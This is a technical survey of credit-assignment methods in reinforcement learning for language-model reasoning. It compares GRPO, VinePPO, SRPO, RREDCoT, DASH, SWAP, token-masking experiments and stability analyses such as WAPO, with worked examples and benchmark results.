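A model can reach the same accuracy in many ways, some of them far from its original behaviour. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) argue that reinforcement learning favours ways that stay close to it because the training is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either with GRPO and no KL penalty or by imitating supplied answers. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their performance on unrelated benchmarks.

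An experiment on the science questions compared four training methods to find the cause. Two were on-policy, meaning they trained on the model's own answers, and two used answers from outside. Each pair included one method that penalized wrong answers and one that didn't. Both on-policy methods moved the model less in KL divergence and caused less forgetting than the other two, so penalties were not the main cause.

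Their theoretical explanation starts with a simple procedure: sample answers from the model, keep the correct ones and learn their distribution. Of all the distributions that contain only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. Under certain assumptions, repeated policy gradient updates also converge to the nearest fully correct policy the model can represent. One assumption is that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which a neural network does not guarantee. In addition, real training usually stops well short of perfect accuracy.

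Staying close to the starting model does not necessarily improve the reasoning. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer through sound reasoning 20% of the time and through flawed reasoning 5% of the time. The nearest fully correct distribution keeps the ratio between these two kinds of right answer, so 80% of its answers come from sound reasoning and 20% from flawed reasoning. Its KL divergence from the base is $\log_2(1/0.25) = 2$ bits. A distribution with only sound reasoning is farther away, at $\log_2(1/0.20)$, or about 2.32 bits. Training that followed the shortest path would therefore make both kinds of right answer four times as common.

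The trained model tends to stay close to the base model because of the training process, not the objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without a KL penalty, the objective does not refer to the base model. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) argues that the changes are local because training applies the reward to text that the model already tends to produce. Over a long run, however, the model can move away from the base model in many small steps, each starting where the last one ended.

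Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, question how much on-policy training contributes. They trained small models to match the token probabilities of larger ones, and separately varied the learning rate and which model wrote the text. At the lower rate, average scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At five times that rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and which model had written the text made comparatively little difference.

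Their training gave detailed feedback at every token, so it is not a direct test of learning from one reward. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the best results from dozens of settings for each method, so a single badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain their findings. Still, small updates may explain some of the stability. Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth, a tenth of the lower rate in the Piskorz experiments.

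Sparse changes in token probabilities are also different from sparse changes in parameters. Earlier work found that reinforcement learning leaves most parameters unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which very small updates round to zero. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, performance was the same but the parameter changes were no longer sparse.

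### Implausible tokens in correct answers

Cancellation fails when a correct answer contains a bizarre token that no other answer contains, because there are no opposing copies to cancel its credit. The token also has a very low probability, so its gradient is close to the maximum size.

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, give an example from the training of Qwen3-4B. The model began a geometry problem by restating it as a broken table, then produced scraps of formulas, some Korean and the word "Daisy". It started again, restated the problem properly and got the right answer, 100. Every token received an advantage of +2.65, which is what GRPO gives the only correct answer in a group of eight.

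To test whether such passages persist, Claude Opus 5.5 marked local errors in correct answers from the first 50 updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint. The errors did not quickly disappear, though their share of the text can't be determined from the counts alone.

Lou and colleagues then reduced the positive credit for tokens that were unusually rare for their context. If a model's entropy corresponds to an even choice among $n$ tokens, their method flags any token with a probability below $0.01/n$. A token with a probability of 0.001 is flagged if the model was nearly certain of another one ($n = 1.1$), but not if it had about 20 plausible options. Flagged tokens keep between 10% and 100% of their positive credit, depending on how rare they are. The method doesn't treat every rare token as a mistake, because that would suppress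 useful discoveries.

Across eight benchmarks, the method raised the 1.7B model's average accuracy from 28.6% to 31.8% and improved three larger models by 2.2 to 3.2 points. In a separate comparison on the 1.7B model, cutting the flagged tokens' positive credit to zero gave 29.1%, while the gradual reduction gave 31.7%, which suggests that some of the flagged tokens were worth learning.

### A sparse result from dense credit

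DAPO and SimpleRL gave every token of an answer the same advantage, yet the changes were concentrated in a small part of the text. Sparse changes therefore don't show that only a few tokens received credit. A token's probability may have stayed the same because strong opposing updates canceled out, as they nearly did for "Let's solve for x".

Giving those tokens no credit at all would therefore train the model differently. In the earlier example, the algebra in the second answer became more likely only because the correct answer's copy received credit. If the developer set that copy's advantage to zero but left the second answer alone, the same line would get −0.58 instead of +0.81. Selective training has to treat matching steps alike, or it may make sound steps less likely.

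The final pattern of changes is also a poor guide to where credit should go during training. Meng and colleagues tried two opposite adjustments to DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One gave up to 15% more weight to tokens whose probabilities had just changed a lot, and the other gave those tokens up to 15% less. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 45.1% with the first and to 44.9% with the second.

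## Methods that locate the decisive steps

GRPO distinguishes decisive steps only to the extent that credit for the other steps cancels out. Several newer methods try to identify decisive steps directly. Most start from the change in value that a step causes, and they differ mainly in how they estimate that change and how much computation that takes.

### Credit as a change in value

Let $V_0$ be the value before the first step and $V_k$ the value after step $k$. In a chain of $n$ steps, $V_n$ is simply the reward $R$, because the checker has scored the answer. The credit of step $k$ is

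$$c_k = V_k - V_{k-1}.$$

As in the earlier four-step chain, the credits add up to the reward minus the starting value:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k = (V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (R - V_{n-1}) = R - V_0,$$

because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, treat this total as a budget, which GRPO spreads evenly over the chain.

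Take a chain of five steps that ends in a correct answer:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 |

The credits sum to 0.70, which is 1 minus 0.30. If the model had gotten the last step wrong, that step would have received −0.75 and the total would have been −0.30. Step 2 would have kept its +0.45, whereas GRPO would have penalized it along with every other step.

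Step 3 is a mistake, and step 4 repairs most of it. Their combined credit is −0.05, so the model gains nothing by making mistakes in order to fix them.

A step can be necessary and still get zero credit. The value before a step is the average over everything the model might write next, so the credit compares the step with the model's usual alternatives. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model has to find a/b, given that (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is purely imaginary. The value starts at 0.4 and jumps to 1.0 when the model multiplies out the brackets. The solution still needs the next three steps, including the one that states the answer, but they get zero credit because the model was already certain to get them right.

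A step regains this credit if it becomes unreliable. Suppose later training damages one of those three steps, so that the model gets it right only 90% of the time and a mistake there ruins the answer. The correct version earns +0.10 and the wrong one −0.90, which pushes the model back towards the correct version. A method that permanently excluded the step from training would lack this safeguard.

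### Sampling continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the accuracy of PPO's value network at intermediate points in a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions. They generated 256 continuations from each point and used the share of correct answers as the true value. The network's estimates were off by 0.11 on average. When given five possible next steps, it picked the best one at close to the rate of chance for most of training. Its explained variance, a standard check on value networks, had looked good at 0.7 to 0.9. A network can score well on that check by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, even if it can't identify good steps.

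VinePPO estimates values by sampling instead of using a value network. At every step boundary, it gives the model the question and the steps so far, generates nine continuations and averages their rewards. Each token receives the credit assigned to its step. VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate values, and the model does not learn from them directly.

On the MATH benchmark, the 7B model reached 46.0% accuracy with VinePPO, 42.8% with PPO and 36.4% with GRPO. A 1.1B model reached 23.0%, 18.1% and 17.8% respectively. The VinePPO and PPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, so comparing them gives unusually clean evidence that better credit assignment improves accuracy. Each training round took up to twice as long with VinePPO as with PPO on the 7B model, and up to five times as long on the 1.1B model. Even so, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of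 the time on the larger model and a third of the time on the smaller one.

The computation needed grows quickly with the length of the chain. For a chain of 20 steps and 10,000 tokens, sampling nine continuations from the start of each step would take about 945,000 tokens if each ran as long as the rest of the original chain. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used 100 GPU-hours to estimate values by sampling for just 30 competition problems, with at most 40 segments per chain. Cutting the continuations short saves computation, but they found that it also discards many that would have reached the right answer.

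### The noise in eight continuations

Each continuation is right or wrong, so if the true value is $\theta$, the average of $K$ continuations has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{K}}.$$

When the true value is 0.5, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.18. A step's credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.25.

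Step 2 in the table, with its credit of +0.45, would usually stand out, but step 1 would not, because its true credit is +0.05 and the standard error is 0.23. With eight continuations before step 1 and eight after it, its estimated credit would be positive only 48% of the time, zero 21% and negative 31%. Reducing the standard error to half of step 1's true credit would take 700 continuations at each point.

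The errors in these estimates are random, so they average out over many chains. An estimate that is too high also adds credit to the step before it and subtracts the same amount from the step after it, so the total credit doesn't change. This may be why VinePPO still beat PPO on the 1.1B model with a single continuation per point, by 19.9% to 18.1%.

The noise makes this credit less sparse in practice than in theory. A step that leaves the value at 0.5 should get zero credit, but with eight continuations it typically gets something like +0.25 or −0.25. Credit is reliably zero only where the outcome is settled and all the continuations agree.

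Zhang points out that feeding text back to a model does not exactly restore the state of the computation that first produced it, so even identical branches can differ. Researchers can measure this additional noise by repeating the same branch several times.

### Restarting at a suspected mistake

A training method can sample from one promising point in a solution instead of estimating a value at every step. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), in which the model writes its solution as a series of separate thoughts. When a solution fails, SRPO prompts the same model to identify the first wrong thought, deletes everything from there on and generates four new continuations. Each continuation's advantage comes from comparing it with the other three, and the update leaves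 out the beginning they share. SRPO also trains on four ordinary solutions to the same question with normal GRPO.

The shared beginning would get little net credit even without this exclusion. The four advantages add up to zero, so the updates to the beginning would cancel if the four solutions were equally long.

Samanta and colleagues give a theoretical account of why the choice of restart point should matter. They compare random restarts with an ideal procedure that restarts only where a clearly better step is available. If a tenth of the points the model visits are of this kind, the ideal procedure needs 1% as many samples and guarantees about five times as much improvement per update. It also changes the model's behaviour only at those points. In a real network, leaving tokens out of an update can't guarantee that the model's behaviour at those tokens stays the same, because of gradient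 coupling.

In the experiments, random restarts did about as well as GRPO, and SRPO had the best result of the trained models on 7 of 10 benchmarks for a 14B model and 6 of 10 for a 7B model. Although the training problems were olympiad mathematics, the 14B model scored 25.5% on that benchmark with SRPO, 25.0% with GRPO and 26.0% before any training. The largest gain was in physics, at 45.5% against 26.9%, but the SRPO figure had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs. The benefit was clearer in coding, where SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO, though on the problems it had trained on, with different unit tests.

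Samanta and colleagues also checked the restart points on coding problems against the judgement of Claude Opus 4.5. About half came too late, so the beginning, which the training update left out, already contained the error. At least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time after an error-free beginning, compared with 16.3% after a faulty one. After a faulty beginning, training rewards the model for succeeding despite the error but does not discourage the error itself. The successful continuation may have corrected the mistake openly or carried on as if it had never happened, and the tests would pass either way.

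### Learning only after two attempts diverge

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to mathematics and to tasks with many turns, such as finding objects in a simulated household. After a poor attempt, the model writes a diagnosis, identifies the turn where it first went wrong, and tries again from there with the diagnosis in view. Training then updates the model only on the part after the two attempts diverge.

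On multi-step tasks, restarting partway through meant the model had to generate 28% to 34% fewer turns. R3L scored first or second in all 27 combinations of model and benchmark, but the credit rule contributed little to its performance. With a 1.5B model, the full method beat GRPO by an average of 8.3 points over nine benchmarks, and removing the credit rule lowered its score by only 0.8 points. The guided retries and a threefold weight on successful attempts mattered more.

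The retries may also make the reasoning less coherent. The program removes the diagnosis from the training text so that the model learns to make the better move unprompted. But if the diagnosis suggested working modulo 7, the corrected attempt may start doing so with no stated reason. The update then makes the model more likely to take that step without explanation.

Shi and colleagues tracked how far the model moved from the reference model. On the household task, GRPO's KL divergence rose above 10 after 200 updates, while R3L's stayed low without a KL penalty. This is evidence against severe drift in R3L over the text as a whole, but the measurement does not separate the excluded turns from the others, and the credit rule was only one of several differences between R3L and GRPO.

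### Redistributing the final reward

As Ielanskyi and colleagues describe it, the 2019 algorithm RUDDER trains a separate network to predict the final reward and uses its predictions to pass that reward back to the actions responsible. The total reward must stay the same, a condition called *return equivalence*, so that the best policy under the new rewards is also best under the old ones. In the ideal redistribution, each action immediately receives credit for its whole effect, and the expected future reward is always zero.

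RREDCoT applies this idea to reasoning chains without a second network or additional samples. The program splits a finished chain into segments, preferring boundaries where entropy is high. At each boundary, it computes the probability that the model would give the correct answer $y^*$ if it stopped reasoning there, and the probability that it would write out a known solution $u^*$. If $p_k$ stands for the model's probabilities after segment $k$, that segment's share of the reward is proportional to

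$$\big[p_k(y^*) - p_{k-1}(y^*)\big] + \big[p_k(u^*) - p_{k-1}(u^*)\big].$$

The second bracket is there because a good plan may not help the model answer immediately. A useful substitution, for example, leaves the answer hard to guess but should make the rest of the known solution more likely.

The estimate can be too low when a problem has several good solutions and the model takes a sound route that differs from the known one. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the differences could even be "nonsensical", but they expect this to be rare in mathematics.

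Training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as GRPO. With chains of up to 25,000 tokens, a 4B model scored higher than with GRPO on AIME 2024 (90.8% against 85.0%) and AIME 2026 (47.5% against 44.2%), but lower on AIME 2025 (58.3% against 60.0%). Each difference is at most two problems.

OPPO compares the probability of each token with and without the correct answer in the prompt, and uses the ratio to update a running estimate of success. This kind of estimate can go wrong because a token can raise it just by resembling the answer, even in a flawed step of a wrong solution. When Li and colleagues trained a 4B model directly on the resulting credits, it scored 43.0% on AIME 2024, below GRPO's 46.4%, and its reward began to fall after about 150 updates.

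They fixed this by taking the sign of every credit from the final outcome and only its size from the estimate, which raised the score to 49.5%. But this gives up the main advantage of value differences. In the five-step example, the credit for the mistake in step 3 would change from −0.40 to +0.40 before normalization, and training would reinforce the mistake almost as strongly as the decisive second step.

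### Intermediate answers

Models often state an answer, keep reasoning and then change it. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses these intermediate answers as ready-made checkpoints. Its method, DASH, searches the chain for phrases such as "the answer is" and compares each answer with the correct one. The reasoning between one answer and the next gets positive credit if the new answer is right and negative credit if it is wrong. The penalty grows during a wrong stretch, up to three times its initial size, and each repeated confirmation of a right answer gets less credit than the last.

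If a chain finds x = 5 but ends with 15, DASH penalizes only the reasoning that led from 5 to 15 and gives weak positive credit to the reasoning that led to 5.

DASH gives the text before the first answer the ordinary advantage if the chain ends correctly, and no credit if the model never finds the right answer. So when a model gives only one answer and it is wrong, DASH leaves all the text before that answer unscored. Training can discourage errors in that text only indirectly, by reinforcing other chains.

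DASH needs no extra model or samples. Adding it to Dr. GRPO raised a 4B model's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.5%, though the model's AIME 2025 score fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. Adding it to ordinary GRPO improved three models by 0.5, 1.5 and 4.1 points. In a test of DASH's components on the 4B model, the special treatment of text before the first answer contributed 0.8 points, and partial reward for chains that reached the right answer and then lost it contributed 2.9.

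Lee and colleagues are among the few to have looked at the wording of the reasoning after training. Phrases that announce a change of approach were 41% less common than with Dr. GRPO, and hedges such as "wait" were 14% less common. Phrases that point out a contradiction, such as "can't be right", were 13% more common. The researchers take this to mean that the model had become better at catching its own errors, which fits the higher accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. On AIME 2025, however, contradiction phrases increased while accuracy fell. Phrase counts also don't show whether the contradictions were real or whether the steps around them were valid.

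### Penalizing steps that add nothing

In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use step credit to shorten reasoning chains. They cut each chain into steps of about 350 tokens and measure the probability of the correct answer after each step. Only 4% of steps raised that probability by more than 0.5, and most barely changed it.

Their method, SWAP, rewards a step only if it sets a new record. If $\ell_k$ is the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens after step $k$, the step's progress reward is

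$$\Delta_k = \max\big(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\big).$$

This rule gives +0.05, +0.45, 0, 0 and +0.20 when applied to the values in the five-step example instead of log-probabilities. The mistake in step 3 and the repair in step 4 both get zero because neither raises the value above the 0.80 already reached.

SWAP also penalizes correct answers that are longer than the median correct answer to the same question, and most of this penalty falls on the steps with the smallest gains. Every token still receives ordinary outcome credit, so even a step with no progress reward is scored.

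A 1.5B model's average answer shrank from 9,775 to 3,486 tokens while its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. Spreading the same penalty evenly over the steps gave equal accuracy, but answers averaged 4,676 tokens, so the step measurements mainly helped shorten the answers. When the researchers removed the outcome credit and trained on step rewards alone, accuracy fell to 45.4%, below that of the untrained model.

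One reason may be that SWAP measures how well the model could answer immediately. A substitution that raises the chance of eventual success from 0.20 to 0.90 may receive no reward, because the model still couldn't state the answer without doing the algebra. SWAP partly compensates by adding the rewards of later steps to the credit of earlier tokens, but this adds as much credit to the false starts before the substitution as to the substitution itself.

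Training with the same measure could remove text that a reader needs. The sentence "let n be the number of red cards" does not make the answer easier to guess, yet every later step that mentions n depends on it. If training deletes such sentences, the chain becomes shorter and less coherent, though its accuracy may not change. Li and colleagues report that steps with positive gains became more common after training, which confirms that the penalty had its intended effect. They measured progress towards the answer but did not measure whether the remaining steps still had their premises.

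### What a change in value leaves out

All these methods test whether a step helps the current model get the right answer. Zhang warns against using the word "credit" for several things, including how well a step predicts success, how much information it adds and how plausible it is. A step can score high on one of these and low on another.

Suppose a model solving 3x + 1 = 16 writes that 16 is a prime number and never uses the claim. Its chance of success is 0.95 both before and after the claim, so the claim gets zero credit, and even perfect value estimates would not correct the error. GRPO has no consistent tendency to correct it either, as with the harmless sign slip, but it randomly makes the claim more or less likely. Accurate value estimates would avoid these random updates.

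Miracle steps, which are lucky guesses with no derivation, are a more serious problem. A miracle step that raises the value from 0.10 to 0.95 receives +0.85 credit, nearly twice as much as the decisive step in the five-step example. A method that finds decisive steps accurately will therefore reinforce miracle steps more strongly than GRPO does, because it concentrates the credit on them. A separate judge of each step's correctness, such as a process reward model, could detect miracle steps, which can't be identified from the change in value alone.

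A sound first step can also get negative credit when the model chooses a valid approach that it can't yet carry out. If the model's chance of success falls from 0.40 to 0.15, the step gets −0.25, and training steers the model towards an easier route, which may be a guess.

The main experiments in these papers did not test how often any of this happens. None measured whether training changed the validity or coherence of the steps that received little or no credit. The most encouraging evidence is indirect. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO at the same KL divergence from the starting model. More precise credit apparently let the model improve with less change to the rest of its behaviour, although a model with a small KL divergence can still produce a few bad steps.

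## Experiments that train on only some of the tokens

The methods in the previous section change several things at once, so it is hard to tell what happens to steps that get no credit. *Masking* is a more direct test. It keeps the ordinary advantage on some tokens and sets it to zero on the rest. If reasoning deteriorates without credit, this should be easiest to see when a developer masks most of the chain.

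### Training on the most uncertain fifth

The 20% figure in S-trace comes from an experiment by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In each batch, they updated the model using only the 20% of tokens where its predictions had the highest entropy. They used no KL penalty, so nothing directly kept the model's predictions at the other 80% from changing.

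| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Answer length, all tokens | Answer length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers to each problem. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 32B model rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the 8B model only on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, it performed substantially worse.

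Masking 80% of the tokens removes much less than 80% of the training signal. In a sample of over a million tokens written by Qwen3-8B, more than half had an entropy below about 0.015 bits, which means the model gave one token a probability of at least 99.8%. A token with that probability has a gradient only 1/250 as large as that of a token at 50%, so ordinary training would hardly have acted on it directly.

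The confident tokens still matter to the chain. They mostly finish words and mathematical expressions, while the uncertain ones are often words such as "wait", "since" and "suppose". Wang and colleagues tested both groups by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. Extra randomness at the confident tokens could reduce the text to nonsense, but it did much less harm at the uncertain ones. The confident tokens therefore have to stay predictable, though pretraining had apparently already made them predictable enough.

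The researchers suggest that masking helped by preserving exploration, since the model's overall entropy stayed higher when it trained on 20% of the tokens than on 10%, 50% or all of them. The evidence outside the Qwen family is weak. Llama-3.1-8B also did better with the mask, but only after imitating solutions from a Qwen model, and its AIME scores were low with or without the mask.

### Why a masked token can still change

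Setting a token's advantage to zero removes only that token's own term from the update. The scored tokens still affect it through gradient coupling, because they depend on the same parameters. In the earlier example, where two copies of a phrase had an inner product of 0.8, a masked copy would still get 0.8 × 1.73, or about +1.38, from a scored copy in the correct answer. This may help if the phrase is right in both places, and do harm if it is wrong where the masked copy appears.

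The mask also prevents training from directly correcting errors in the masked tokens. If coupling causes more errors in a masked calculation, more answers fail, but the penalty goes to the scored tokens around the calculation. Training may then discourage a good decision because the model carried it out badly.

Wang and colleagues' selection rule is a partial safeguard because it measures entropy with the current model. A routine token that becomes uncertain can move into the fifth of tokens that are scored and receive credit again, but a token the model becomes confidently wrong about would stay masked. The trained models' high accuracy makes widespread damage of this kind unlikely, but it can't rule out errors that leave the answer unchanged.

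### A random fifth works almost as well

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, tested whether it matters which tokens a model trains on. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with a version of DAPO and no KL penalty. In a preliminary experiment, training on a random 20% of the tokens gave an accuracy of 42.60%, which is 97.8% of the 43.55% reached by training on all tokens.

A random sample of tokens gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the full gradient. If the program keeps a share $p$ of $T$ tokens, the expected squared error is about

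$$\frac{1-p}{pT}\,\overline{V},$$

where $\overline{V}$ is the average squared size of a token's gradient. With $p = 0.2$ and 10,000 tokens, this is only 0.0004 times $\overline{V}$.

This result is little evidence about steps that never receive credit. A random mask leaves out different tokens in each answer, so every kind of step gets credit about a fifth of the time. If the model starts making a certain mistake, the tokens that receive credit will soon include some instances of it. A mask that always excludes the same kind of token is a harder test.

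### Concentrated and diffuse attention

Li and colleagues therefore selected tokens by *attention entropy*. Before a language model predicts a token, each of its layers gathers information from earlier positions, and the *attention weights* determine how much comes from each one. The weights $a_{t,j}$ for token $t$ add up to 1 over the $N_t$ positions it can see. Their normalized entropy is

$$H_t = \frac{-\sum_j a_{t,j}\log a_{t,j}}{\log N_t}.$$

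If a token can attend to 1,000 positions and spreads its attention evenly over four of them, $H_t$ is $\log 4 / \log 1000$, or about 0.2. If it spreads its attention evenly over 250, $H_t$ is about 0.8. This attention entropy differs from the predictive entropy that Wang and colleagues used. For example, a model may give "wait" and "then" similar probabilities as the next word while attending to only a few earlier tokens. Across 97,995 tokens, the correlation between the two measures was only −0.19.

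Li and colleagues measured attention entropy in one middle layer and trained on the 20% of tokens in each answer where it was lowest or highest. The table also includes their version of the predictive entropy experiment.

| Tokens in the update | AIME | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83% | 34.39% |
| Random 20% | 8.12% | 33.70% |
| 20% with the highest predictive entropy | 1.84% | 34.35% |
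| 20% with the most concentrated attention | 5.60% | 31.72% |
| 20% with the most diffuse attention, all runs | 4.62% | 22.10% |
| 20% with the most diffuse attention, surviving runs | 12.31% | 35.80% |

Training on concentrated attention was stable but levelled off early. Training on diffuse attention collapsed in five of eight runs, and the first signs appeared after about 22 updates on average. Some runs began to produce very short answers. In others, the answer length jumped, or accuracy improved and then declined.

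The three surviving runs had the best AIME score in the table, but comparing them with the other methods is unfair because the score leaves out the runs that failed. They also beat training on all tokens on OlympiadBench, by 37.2% to 34.2%, but did worse on the other two benchmarks. Without AIME, their average was 43.6%, against 43.9% for training on all tokens. Li and colleagues treat these runs as a sign that tokens with diffuse attention carry some useful information, rather than as a method to copy.

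Training on the tokens with high predictive entropy almost exactly matched the average score from training on all tokens, but only because better scores on MATH and Minerva made up for the fall on AIME. Wang and colleagues had found a small AIME gain with the same base model. However, their models could write up to 20,480 tokens, compared with 8,192 in Li and colleagues' experiments, and the two teams used different training problems. The AIME scores in the table are also so low that the fall from 5.83% to 1.84% amounts to little more than one problem out of 30. The fall is therefore only weak evidence that predictive entropy doesn't always find the right tokens.

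Sparse credit can do serious damage when it goes to the wrong tokens. Li and colleagues also tried masks based on position. When they trained on only the first fifth of each answer, answers quickly shrank and accuracy stayed near zero. Training on the last fifth worked better but remained well below training on all tokens. When they trained on the fifth of tokens with the lowest predictive entropy, scores stayed close to zero on most measures and the answers eventually shrank to almost nothing.

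### Comparing the gradients

To look for the cause, Li and colleagues compared the gradient of each group, $g_S$, with the gradient of all tokens, $g_{\text{full}}$. The *cosine* between two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A group's contribution to the full update depends on both its direction and its size:

$$\frac{\langle g_S, g_{\text{full}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{full}}\rVert^2} = \text{cosine} \times \frac{\lVert g_S\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{full}}\rVert}.$$

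If a gradient is twice as large as the full gradient but has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with it, its component in the full gradient's direction is just 0.2 times the full gradient's length. The rest of it moves the model in a direction perpendicular to the full gradient.

The gradient from random tokens stayed closest to the full gradient, as expected from the sampling argument. The gradient from tokens with concentrated attention had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the full gradient early in training, which later declined. Tokens with diffuse attention could have large gradients, but these agreed poorly with the full gradient in the middle of training, and their contribution fluctuated.

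These measurements are consistent with the collapses but don't fully explain them. By one measure, the cosine varied more during training with concentrated attention than with diffuse attention, yet only the diffuse runs collapsed. Li and colleagues attribute this variation to a steady decline rather than erratic jumps. The full gradient also contains credit for harmful steps, so agreement with it does not guarantee usefulness.

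### Weighting tokens instead of removing them

Li and colleagues next tried weighting the tokens, because useful signal was spread over all of them. Tokens with concentrated attention got the largest weights early in training, and the emphasis gradually shifted to tokens with diffuse attention over the first 80 updates. The method multiplied each token's ordinary advantage by its weight and added no new reward or judge.

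The average across the four benchmarks rose from 34.39% to 37.40% when the program took attention entropy from a shallow layer. The average was 37.15% with a middle layer and 37.35% with a deep one. The method also raised the averages of two other Qwen models by about 3.6 points each.

The final weights still differed widely between tokens. If the attention entropies in a batch range from 0 to 1, a token at 0.5 ends up with a weight of about 0.35, and one close to 0 gets almost none. Training came to rely most on the high-entropy tokens, which had caused collapse when trained alone. It may have stayed stable because of the early updates on tokens with concentrated attention, or because tokens with intermediate entropy kept part of their credit.

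A test of the reverse order supports the second explanation. Moving from diffuse to concentrated attention averaged 36.85%, nearly as good as the 37.15% for the original order with the same layer. The original order was much better on AIME, at 9.75% against 3.78%, but worse on the other three benchmarks combined.

### Four groups of tokens, trained separately

*Training collapse* is a sharp and lasting fall in reward, during which the model often produces repetitive, random or very short text. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces it to how each update shifts probability between tokens.

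They call a token a *peak* if its probability is at least $C = \sum_i p_i^2$ and a *valley* if it is lower. $C$ is the average probability of a token drawn from the model's own distribution. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then $C$ is 0.46, so the first is a peak and the others are valleys. An update on the sampled token $s$ with advantage $A$ changes the probability of any other token $i$ by about

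$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta A\, p_i\,(C - p_s - p_i).$$

Suppose the model samples the token with probability 0.1 and the answer is right. The probability of the 0.6 token falls, because 0.46 − 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.24, but the probability of the 0.3 token rises slightly, because 0.46 − 0.1 − 0.3 = +0.06. Rewarding an unlikely token can therefore also raise the probability of another token that the model did not sample, which makes its predictions more spread out.

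YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on each combination of token type and advantage sign separately:

| Tokens in the update | Typical effect on entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks in above-average answers | Falls | Stable, but soon levelled off |
| Valleys in above-average answers | Rises | Collapsed into increasingly random text |
| Peaks in below-average answers | Rises | Collapsed into increasingly random text |
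| Valleys in below-average answers | Falls | Improved early, then collapsed into repetitive or generic text |

Training on only the valleys in above-average answers led to collapse, but training on all the tokens in those answers was stable and performed about as well as DAPO. The peaks apparently kept predictions from spreading out too far. A mask can therefore do harm even if every token it keeps deserves its credit, because it may remove updates that would have balanced the remaining ones.

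This is the basis of Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), which drops all updates from answers with a negative advantage. In tests on mathematics and on questions that required searching for information, WAPO was stable with all three models, while DAPO collapsed in several cases. WAPO's gains were largest on the search questions. On AIME 2025, which was not part of the training data, Qwen3-4B scored 38.4% with WAPO and 45.1% with GRPO.

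WAPO also lacks the cancellation between right and wrong answers. Its stability shows that training can work without this cancellation, but steps common to all answers may then receive credit without contributing to the correct answer.

### Harmful updates after an abandoned token

The cause of a collapse may come later in the text than the tokens that look abnormal. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made 1,024 updates from each batch of answers, while standard training often makes about four. Reusing a batch this much saves time, but the model increasingly learns from text that it would no longer write. With a very loose clipping limit, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved quickly and then collapsed.

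Before the collapse, some tokens in below-average answers had become extremely unlikely. Tian and colleagues call a token a *trigger* if its probability has fallen below a tiny fraction, such as 1/10,000, of what it was when the model wrote the answer. They then masked different parts of the answers that contained triggers:

| Tokens masked in below-average answers | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Collapse |
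| Only the triggers | Collapse |
| Everything after the first trigger except other triggers | Stable |
| Everything after the first trigger | Stable |
| The whole answer | Stable |

The damage thus came mainly from the ordinary-looking text after the trigger. GRPO weights each token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, but ignores how likely the model now is to reach that point. The missing factor is the product of all the earlier ratios,

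$$R_{t-1} = \prod_{j=1}^{t-1}\rho_j.$$

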